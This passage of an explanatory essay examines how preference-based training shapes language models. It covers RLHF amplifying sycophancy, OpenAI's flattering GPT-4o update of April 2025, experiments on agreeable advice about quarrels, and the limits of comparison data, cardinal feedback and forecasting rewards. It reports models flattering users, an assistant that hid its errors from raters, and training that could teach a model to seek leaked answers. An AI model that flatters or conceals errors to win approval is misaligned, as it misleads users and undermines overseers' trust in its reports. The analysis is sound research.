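Suppose the model agrees 40% of the time and every agreeing answer receives 0.5 more reward than every correction. Training raises agreement to about 52% with τ = 1 and to 83% with τ = 0.25. If corrections receive 0.5 more instead, training with τ = 0.25 cuts agreement to 8%. The change also depends on p(1 − p). A model that agrees only 1% of the time before training gains about 0.6 percentage points at τ = 1, because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

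The average gap can mislead a developer who optimizes hard. Suppose each correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, unusually charming, earns 3. Corrections earn more on average, so light optimization at τ = 2 lowers agreement from 40% to 35%. Harder optimization at τ = 0.5 raises agreement to 79% because it heavily favors the charming answers, which earn the most. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. They show that reversals can also occur when a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so they don't depend on reinforcement learning.

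In the experiments in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the reward gap predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift. The paper attributes the gap to the labels, since optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. As evidence that raters have this bias, it cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), that work found that raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset Wu later used for the choice-blindness experiment, were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing for such preferences sometimes reduced truthfulness.

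Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This penalty would be difficult to apply to a family quarrel, because they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and somebody would have to know which of the user's beliefs are false.

### Why users reward agreement

The woman who asked whether her sister was being unreasonable can tell at once whether a reply takes her side, but not whether it is fair. If she gives a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with her, her rating reflects how the reply felt before she acted on it. Most of the harm from bad advice may fall on her sister, who can't rate the reply.

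Likewise, the accountant who wants to become a nurse can see immediately that a reply is encouraging, but the developer will train on her click long before she finds out whether the encouragement was justified.

The model usually has no more access to the missing facts than the user does, so it is in much the same position as the model that had to answer questions about a passage it could not read. Giving it more of the conversation will not supply the sister's account. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 experiment in which models validated both sides of moral conflicts, depending on whose perspective they received. Such a model could side with each sister if both consulted it.

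A paid rater has no stake in a user's quarrel. Chandna and colleagues similarly distinguish annotator feedback from user feedback. They doubt that much can be learned about annotator feedback from Wen's experiment, but they accept that optimizing for user feedback has already produced misleading models in practice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It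 thought the clicks had probably increased the sycophancy further, because users can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

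The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If users like flattering replies, a reward based on their clicks will favour flattery, and the resulting model will also do well in a trial that measures clicks. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

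This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data in training was risky in any form. OpenAI still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both views could be right if the two buttons carry different information. A user who clicks thumbs-down because a program crashed has tested the answer, while a user who clicks thumbs-up because the model endorsed their angry letter may not have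 sent it yet.

### Experiments on advice about quarrels

The GPT-4o episode had no control group. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. To check how often existing models take the user's side, they first gave eleven models from 2025 or earlier 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

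In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

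| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each figure compares people who received the agreeable replies with people who received the critical ones. Repairing the relationship included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing their own behaviour. Telling participants that a reply came from a person rather than an AI system made no significant difference to either measure, nor did making the replies' style warmer or more mechanical.

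Participants also preferred the agreeable replies. In the preprint, which covers the first imagined-dispute experiment and the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people in both experiments rated the quality of the agreeable replies about 9% higher. They were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions, and they trusted it more. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward replies that left people less willing to make up with the other person.

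The live chat had no neutral condition, because the comparison model had instructions to call the person's actions unjustified. Part of the difference may therefore be an effect of criticism rather than flattery. People may also have rated the critical model lower because it was harsh or condemned them on thin evidence. A model that took no side and asked what the other person would say might have received ratings as high as the agreeable model's.

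It is also unclear how often the agreeable model was wrong in the live chat, because Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody heard from the other party. For the imagined disputes they used the forum's verdict, which is also an untested opinion, though from people with no stake in the quarrel. All the experiments asked people straight afterwards what they would do, and none followed up to see whether they apologized or whether the relationship recovered.

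### Ignorance or the wish to be agreed with

Wen's raters had no personal stake in the answers and earned more for being right. When they approved a fabricated quotation or a program that failed most of its tests, it was probably because they could not spot the problem in the time they had. More time or better tests should reduce such errors, and critiques or debate might too.

The wish to be agreed with can cause harm even when the rater has all the facts. Someone who knows his poem is ordinary may still click thumbs-up when a model calls it brilliant. Giving him more time or evidence would not change the label, because he isn't mistaken about the poem. The developer would need to find a different rater or ask him a different question.

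In a quarrel, both causes usually lead the user to prefer agreement. She doesn't know her sister's side, and she would like to be right. Hindsight feedback, which a rater gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome, could supply missing facts but would not remove her wish for agreement. The two causes may also be hard to separate in one person. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Many people who preferred agreement may therefore have believed it was an honest assessment, in which case their wish to be right had shaped what they believed.

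Cheng's experiments were not designed to separate the causes. Participants rated the agreeable reply 0.64 points higher in quality when imagining a dispute and 0.46 points higher when discussing their own conflict. If personal stake were the main cause, the second difference should probably be larger. This is weak evidence, though, because participants in the imagined dispute were trying to put themselves in the writer's place, and the replies differed between the experiments.

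A better test would vary the rater's stake and the rater's information separately. Researchers could record pairs of people doing a joint task that tends to cause disagreements, such as dividing a payment for unequal work. One member of each pair would then write to a model for advice. The writer and a group of strangers would each choose between two replies, one that takes the writer's side and one that says the writer was mostly at fault. Half of the writers and half of the strangers would choose after reading only the writer's account, and the rest would also watch the recording before choosing.

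The table shows invented results for cases where the recording supports the critical reply. Each figure is the share of people who chose the reply that sides with the writer.

| | Read the writer's account only | Also watched the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 60% | 30% |
| Writers | 80% | 55% |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, watching the recording lowers the reward for siding with the writer by about 1.2 for both writers and strangers, which measures the effect of ignorance. Being the writer raises that reward by about 1.0, with or without the recording, which measures the effect of having a stake. With these numbers, strangers who have seen the recording would train the model to give the accurate reply, while writers who have seen it would still train the model to take their side.

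The experiment would also need cases in which the writer was right. Otherwise raters who preferred criticism would look more accurate than they were. A writer may also pay most attention to her partner's worst moments in the recording, so some of her wish to be right would still appear as a mistaken belief. To check for this, researchers could ask her which reply she would rather receive and which one she thinks an independent panel would choose after watching the recording, and pay her if her prediction is right. If she predicts the panel's choice correctly but still asks for the other reply, she knows what the evidence supports and would rather be agreed with.

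## What comparisons leave out even when raters are right

Even if every rater could check every answer and never made a mistake, preference data would still leave out how much better one answer is than another. A rater who prefers a safe drug dose to a dangerous one produces the same record as a rater who prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to one with it. Comparisons are ordinal feedback, which gives only the order of the answers, whereas cardinal feedback gives amounts, such as a score for each answer or the size of the gap between two.

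How much better one answer is than another would not matter if a developer could improve every answer separately, because comparisons are enough to find the best answer to a single prompt. But training that improves a model on some prompts often makes it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 held-out comparisons through a training run. The model's average fit to the labels improved, but on 27% of the prompts the fit ended up worse than at the start. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, the developer has to know how much better or worse the answers to each prompt became.

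### An election among strategies

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes the problem as an election. In its simplified picture, a language model learns a fixed set of strategies in pretraining, such as answering directly or checking every step, and later training only teaches it which strategy to use on which prompt. Each prompt is a voter and each strategy is a candidate. A prompt's ballot is a perfect rater's ranking of the answers the strategies produce for it.

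Suppose a model cannot tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives two points for each first place and one for each second place when there are three candidates. Strategy A wins with 4 points, although C has the highest total utility. C is nearly as good as the best answer on every prompt, but it never comes first.

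Standard RLHF makes the same choice. If raters compare every pair of strategies equally often and the developer pools the labels, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank the strategies by number of wins. Here the rewards are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits the general proof to Siththaranjan and colleagues, and objects that Borda can fail to select an option that most voters rank first. Majority rule would not help here, because A beats both B and C on two of the three prompts.

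The rankings would also be the same if C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, but its total would then be 0.3, and A would be the right choice. No training method that receives only the rankings can tell these two cases apart. If the model could recognize the third prompt, comparisons alone would be enough to teach it to use A on the first two prompts and B on the third, for a total of 3.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result with two models and two prompts, where each model gives the better answer to one of the prompts. Two developers can agree on which answers are better but want different models because they care about different prompts. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only comparisons must give them both the same model, and one of them will get the model they didn't want.

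### How large the loss can be

Distortion is the best average utility that training could have achieved, divided by the average utility it did achieve. In the table, choosing A gives a distortion of 2.7/2, or 1.35. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any method of training on comparisons, some utilities make the distortion at least on the order of the square root of the number of strategies.

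The theorem holds even when the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons and can request new ones during training. It assumes far more prompts than strategies, and far more than the model can sort into separate internal categories. It still holds if the utilities of the strategies on each prompt must add up to 1, a restriction that helps the developer by stopping a single prompt from outweighing all the others. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that without some such limit, rankings give little information about total welfare.

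A simplified version of the proof shows where the loss comes from. A model chooses among 100 strategies for prompts from ten equally large groups that it cannot tell apart. Strategy 1 gives the best answers in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on. The trained model must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10% of the time, however it divides its choices. If that is strategy 7, the rankings are compatible with utilities of almost 1 for strategy 7 in group 7 and almost 0 for every other strategy there, while every strategy has a utility of about 0.01 in the other nine groups. Always using strategy 7 would then give an average utility of about 0.11, but the trained model gets at most about 0.02.

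This is a worst case, because the utilities in the proof are chosen after the model's behavior is known. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) studied average distortion in ordinary elections, where each voter's value for each option is drawn at random. If the values are spread evenly over a range, even a random choice achieves at least half of the best total on average. If nearly all the values are 0 and a rare one is 1, no voting rule does much better than a random choice, and average distortion grows in proportion to the number of options. The loss therefore depends on how unevenly the stakes are spread, so comparisons are more likely to mislead a developer whose data mix a few questions about drug doses with thousands about birthday poems.

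### When disagreement reveals strength

The result in the table depends partly on raters making no errors. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose less consistently when two answers are close in value, so the split between their choices indicates the size of the gap. If the utilities in the table are also Bradley–Terry rewards, raters prefer A to C about 52% of the time on each of the first two prompts, where A is better by 0.1, but only 29% of the time on the third, where A is worse by 0.9. Pooled over the three prompts, A wins 45% of its comparisons with C. C also beats B, so with these raters RLHF selects C, the right strategy.

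More discerning raters can undo this. If they are 20 times as sensitive to differences in utility, they prefer A to C 88% of the time on the first two prompts and almost never on the third. A then wins 59% of the pooled comparisons, and RLHF selects A again. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found the same pattern in a model where the voters are users with different tastes and β is their sensitivity to differences in utility. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the one it started from.

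Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 paper, cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The worst-case bounds evidently do not settle how well RLHF serves users on average.

Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated comparisons from a single set of utilities would reveal those utilities, up to a constant. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two answers. Even with many repetitions, a near-unanimous vote against a spelling mistake would look the same as a near-unanimous vote against dangerous medical advice.

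The developer also has to know how the raters' inconsistency depends on utility. Zhao and colleagues consider a variant of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the probability of preferring an answer is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a 90–10 split, and so do 0.009 and 0.001. The developer can work out the ratio of the two utilities on each prompt from the labels, but not whether one prompt matters a hundred times more than another. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for this variant that grows in proportion to the number of strategies, rather than its square root. The bound is larger because they no longer require the utilities on each prompt to add up to 1.

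When raters cannot check the answers to a question, the share who prefer one answer may have little to do with how strongly they prefer it. In the introduction's example, 73 out of 100 raters preferred a polished proof that was wrong because of a sign error. That share reflected how hard the error was to see, not how much a correct proof was worth.

### The backtracking experiment

Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons discourage backtracking, where a model interrupts its reasoning to recheck or revise an earlier step. Backtracking resembles strategy C in the table. On most problems it only lengthens the answer, but on some it catches an error that would have ruined the answer.

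They took 50 questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a more varied benchmark. These numbers come from their appendix, but the main text mentions 50 questions in all. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote ten answers to each question. They discarded the wrong answers and paired correct answers that contained backtracking with correct answers that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for a human rater and chose between the two answers in each pair. Its prompt was either a set of instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT's raters or a short request to pick the better response.

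| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench: backtracking / direct | MATH: backtracking / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Standard | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Short | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Shortest of each | Standard | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| Shortest of each | Short | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |

Gemini favoured direct answers in every row, and the preference was clear on MATH. The main comparison exaggerates the difference in length because it sets the longest backtracking answer against the shortest direct one. The last two rows reduce this problem, although the shortest backtracking answer may still be longer than the direct answer it is paired with. The LiveBench results under standard instructions are too close to show much. No whole number out of 50 rounds to 41%, so some questions must not have produced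 a usable pair. The LiveBench percentages fit a total of 27 pairs, which would make the first result 14 choices to 11, with two undecided.

A simulated rater's choices are weak evidence of what human raters would choose. Gemini's choices may resemble theirs, since developers train chat models on human preferences, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare them with any person's. Most models in Wu's experiments changed a stated choice when urged to reconsider, which is another reason for caution. Zhao and colleagues also did not train a model on Gemini's labels, so they did not observe a decline in backtracking.

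The experiment's main limitation is that both answers in every pair were correct, and using human raters would not have changed that. Choosing the shorter of two correct solutions is reasonable, and discarding wrong answers removed the cases where backtracking is most useful. The experiment shows that a rater may prefer direct answers when both strategies succeed. Whether that preference does any harm depends on how often backtracking succeeds where a direct answer fails, which the experiment does not show.

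In an invented example, a backtracking strategy and a direct strategy each attempt 100 problems. Both solve 60, backtracking alone solves 25, the direct strategy alone solves 5, and neither solves 10. A perfect rater always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. When both answers are correct or both are wrong, the rater prefers the shorter one, which here is always the direct strategy's. The direct strategy therefore wins 75 of the 100 comparisons, although it solves only 65 problems and backtracking solves 85.

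Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the invented example, backtracking would then win by 25 to 5, with 70 ties. They acknowledge that this works only when a coarse grade, such as right or wrong, is enough. Telling raters to reward backtracking would also help, but only if the developer already knows that backtracking is worth rewarding.

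### Asking for amounts

A more general remedy is to collect some cardinal feedback as well. In the three-prompt case, the developer could ask the rater how much the best answer to each prompt and C's answer are worth. The choice between A and C then depends on whether C's answer is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

A rater doesn't have to score every strategy when there are many. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) start from each voter's full ranking and ask what her favourite option is worth. They then search down the ranking for the last option worth at least half as much, the last worth at least a quarter, and so on. Each search takes about log *m* questions for *m* options, because every answer halves the part of the ranking left to search. About log *m* cut-offs are enough, so each voter answers roughly log² *m* questions in total. The method treats the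 options between two cut-offs as equal to the lowest of them, so its estimates are within a constant factor of the truth except for options worth very little. This keeps the distortion below a fixed limit however many options there are.

For 1,000 strategies, this means about 100 questions instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Zhao and colleagues call this a minimal amount of cardinal data, but the count is per voter, which in their analogy means per prompt. Caragiannis and Fehrs later proved that a worst-case guarantee of this kind needs at least on the order of log *m* questions per voter. Nobody knows how many strategies a language model has, so developers can't use either formula to calculate how many questions they need to ask.

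Whitfill and Slocum tested a simpler method on people. They showed five raters pairs of answers and asked for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money is a useful scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a rating of five need not be worth five times a rating of one. The raters gave more than 25,000 amounts and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In a separate check, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Training then fits the difference between the two answers' rewards to the stated amount, instead of using that difference to predict which answer the rater chose.

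In Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a rater could judge which model she preferred overall. Over 401 trials, training on stated amounts favoured the rater's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that had looked promising.

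Whitfill and Slocum also trained two full language models, one on amounts and one on comparisons. The two picked the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% for the model trained on amounts and 51.1% for the model trained on comparisons. When each pair was weighted by the stated amount, the model trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Training on amounts seems to have shifted the model's accuracy towards the pairs that mattered more to raters, without making it better at predicting preferences in general.

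Developers can also get some information about how strongly raters prefer an answer without asking them for prices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" as ordered categories and predicts them to within one step about 85% of the time. The categories do not show how many slight improvements equal a significant one. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from how long a rater takes to choose. But on a question the rater cannot check, a quick choice may only mean that one answer looks better at a glance.

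Scores for single answers are quick to collect, but raters use the scale differently and often give several good answers the top mark. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) found in tests on synthetic data that a mixture of scores and comparisons can beat either alone for the same budget, particularly when the order of the best items matters most. Using a language model to judge how much better one answer is than another would raise a further problem, because the model's choices and its scores do not automatically share a scale (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026).

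### Why scores do not correct mistaken beliefs

All these methods measure how much the rater values an answer given what she believes about it. In Lang and colleagues' software example, the rater overestimated the assistant that hid its errors. If the developer had asked her for scores instead of comparisons, she would have overestimated it in the same way, and training would still have taught the assistant to hide errors.

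Amanatidis and colleagues show that the log² *m* guarantee still holds if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth, so a rater who values everything at up to twice its worth does limited damage. But if a rater misses the error in a worthless proof and gives it 8 out of 10, that score is not within any constant factor of the truth. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that cardinal feedback has to be a good proxy for true utility, and they leave open how to design such feedback.

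Whitfill and Slocum's models provide a little evidence on this point. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model trained on amounts scored 33.7% and the one trained on comparisons scored 33.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 56.4% and 56.7%. Whitfill and Slocum expected similar scores because they did not design the method to teach facts. The experiment also did not measure whether their raters held false beliefs.

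Cardinal feedback can make a mistaken belief more harmful. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate their case with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to the other two, worth 0.2 each. Comparisons favour B by two prompts to one, but the amounts correctly favour A. Now suppose the raters make the same choices and state the same amounts, but they have the medicine backwards, and the answer they value at 100 is the dangerous one. Comparisons still favour B, which is now the safer model, while the amounts favour A by 100 to 0.4.

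## Rewards from outcomes that were later observed

Once the outcome an answer predicted is known, developers no longer have to rely on untested opinions of the answer. They can choose raters whose earlier judgments proved accurate on similar outcomes, or train the model directly on outcomes without raters.

### Which experts learn from experience

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) reviewed both bodies of research and agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition. The work must be regular enough that cues available beforehand predict what follows, and the professional must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

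Neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Infections produce early signs, and blood tests soon show whether a nurse's suspicion was right. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses noticed life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Researchers who reviewed specific cases with the nurses found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. As in Wu's choice-blindness experiment, how well a rater explains a judgment is a poor guide to the quality of the judgment.

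A rater's confidence is not a good guide to her accuracy. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on political forecasting, where feedback comes slowly. He asked professionals to estimate the probabilities of political events and compared their estimates with what happened (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Kahneman and Klein write that the highly educated experts in this 2005 study forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task rather than to the experts, because they think large historical developments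 are too complex for anyone to forecast.

Tetlock's later work found that skill does matter over shorter periods. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament for five university teams. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year with volunteers. Forecasters who took a short course in probabilistic reasoning were 6–11% more accurate than those who did not. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of 10 to 15, and the teams did better every year. It put the most accurate 2% of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own.

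Some people will do well in any one year by luck. If 1,000 people answer twenty yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 21 of them will get at least fifteen right, and the next year those 21 will average ten. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters instead stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics.

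Mellers and colleagues had expected the training course to work by reducing biases. In a statistical model of the forecasts, more than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite teams came from lower noise. Outcome-based selection can therefore produce much better forecasters without removing many of the errors they share.

This research suggests that developers choosing raters should ask how often candidates have made similar judgments and soon learned whether they were right. Years of experience are not enough. The careers adviser from the introduction sees immediately whether a client leaves encouraged but seldom hears from the client four years later, so she may have become expert mainly at encouraging people. Skill can also be narrow. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. A developer could run a small tournament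 and keep the raters with the best scores, but those scores would show only how good the raters are at similar questions.

### Scoring a forecast

The tournament used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. One who says 0.9 scores 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected score is

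$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is p = q. A scoring rule is proper if stating your true belief gives you the best expected score. A penalty equal to the distance between p and y lacks this property. If q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so forecasters would do best to exaggerate.

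A rater who prefers confident answers also rewards exaggeration. Suppose one answer gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 90%, and 65 of 100 raters choose the second because it sounds better informed. The fitted reward for the exaggerated answer will be about 0.6 higher, and training will push the model towards it.

Waiting for the result would not help if the raters still only compared the two answers. The event happens 70% of the time, and whenever it does, the 90% forecast is closer. Raters who correctly choose the closer forecast will therefore prefer the exaggerated one 70% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.85. When the event doesn't happen, the 90% forecast is far off, but the comparisons don't record how far. Feedback can therefore train a model to be overconfident even when it is based on observed outcomes and the raters have no false beliefs.

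### From a question to a reward

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) sets out the training procedure most clearly. It starts with a cutoff date and a question about a later event. With a cutoff of 1 March, for example, the question might be whether a city council will approve a flood barrier by 30 June. The model receives only news articles published up to 1 March, reasons about them and gives a probability. A separate model, which can read later news, then determines whether the council approved the barrier, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the result into a reward.

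The developer can avoid waiting until June by using a question whose answer is already known and hiding everything published after the cutoff. The event must be more recent than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may have been trained on the answer.

For each question, the model produces several forecasts. Suppose the forecasts are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the council approves the barrier. The Brier scores are 0.36, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, and their average is about 0.20. Training makes the reasoning behind the last two forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the first two less likely.

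GRPO, a common training method, also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that this division encourages overconfidence. For example, an event with a true probability of 0.7 might receive two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. Without the division, the reward for the 0.9 forecast is 0.04 above the average if the event happens and 0.16 below it if it doesn't, so its expected value is −0.02. With the division, these become +1 and −1, and the expected value is +0.4, which favours exaggeration. The division discards the size of the error, as the hindsight comparisons did.

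In their experiment, 39.3% of the forecasts from the model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

### What the experiments found

The 2025 experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. Later runs added about 100,000 questions generated by a proprietary system from Lightning Rod Labs, where three of the five authors work. *Future-as-Label*, whose authors all work there, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions. It used a logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper but punishes confident mistakes more heavily. It then tested the model on new generated questions and on questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site.

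| Test questions | Brier score before training | After training | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 1,265 questions (2025) | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
| Metaculus, 293 questions (2026) | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Generated, 500 questions (2026) | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |

On the Polymarket questions, the trained model scored 0.190, with a 95% interval from 0.178 to 0.203. It beat its untrained version clearly and o1, a leading model of the time, more narrowly (p < 0.05). Its score comes from combining seven forecasts per question, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain, although another model trained on the larger set without that step scored 0.192. Calibration also improved, as the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The market's gap was 0.043,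 and its forecasts were much more accurate than any model's.

The gains in *Future-as-Label* are larger, but the untrained model was hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Combining seven of the untrained model's forecasts did not bring it close to the trained model. The paper plots 95% intervals but does not compare the model with human forecasters.

Both experiments supplied the model with news, whereas *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) had the model search for its own during training. The researchers, all at the company Future Principle, trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 others, leaving out questions that were nearly settled according to market odds. After training, the gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also searched less and gave a forecast on nearly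 every question, up from 79%.

They report that it beat every frontier model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper gives no confidence interval for that difference. If the two models' scores typically differed by 0.15 on a single question, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.009, more than four times the reported lead. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both models, and the market scored 0.189.

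In the fourth experiment, *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Chinese universities and research institutes trained three small models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening the models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The following evening, software looked up the results and updated the models. After eight days, all three had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. The paper shows these gains in charts with 95% intervals rather than as numbers.

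### Leaks, luck and selection

If the model reads an article from after the cutoff, it earns the highest reward by finding the answer and stating it with near certainty, so training would teach it to look for leaks. Turtel and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to flag test questions whose news contained information from the future, and excluded those questions. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results with later dates, and had another model, Claude Haiku, judge each remaining result.

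The live design of *FutureWorld* largely avoids the problem, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. But it lets models visit prediction markets, so a model could improve simply by learning to look up the market's price. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the price worsened frontier models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect they measured. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of prediction market sites remains an open problem.

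The software that looks up results can also make mistakes. *Future-as-Label* treats these mistakes as noise, since the software has no access to the model's forecasts and the model can't influence it. That holds for random mistakes, but if the software regularly counted announced projects as finished, the model would learn to overestimate the probability that such projects get finished, just as a reward model learns raters' systematic errors.

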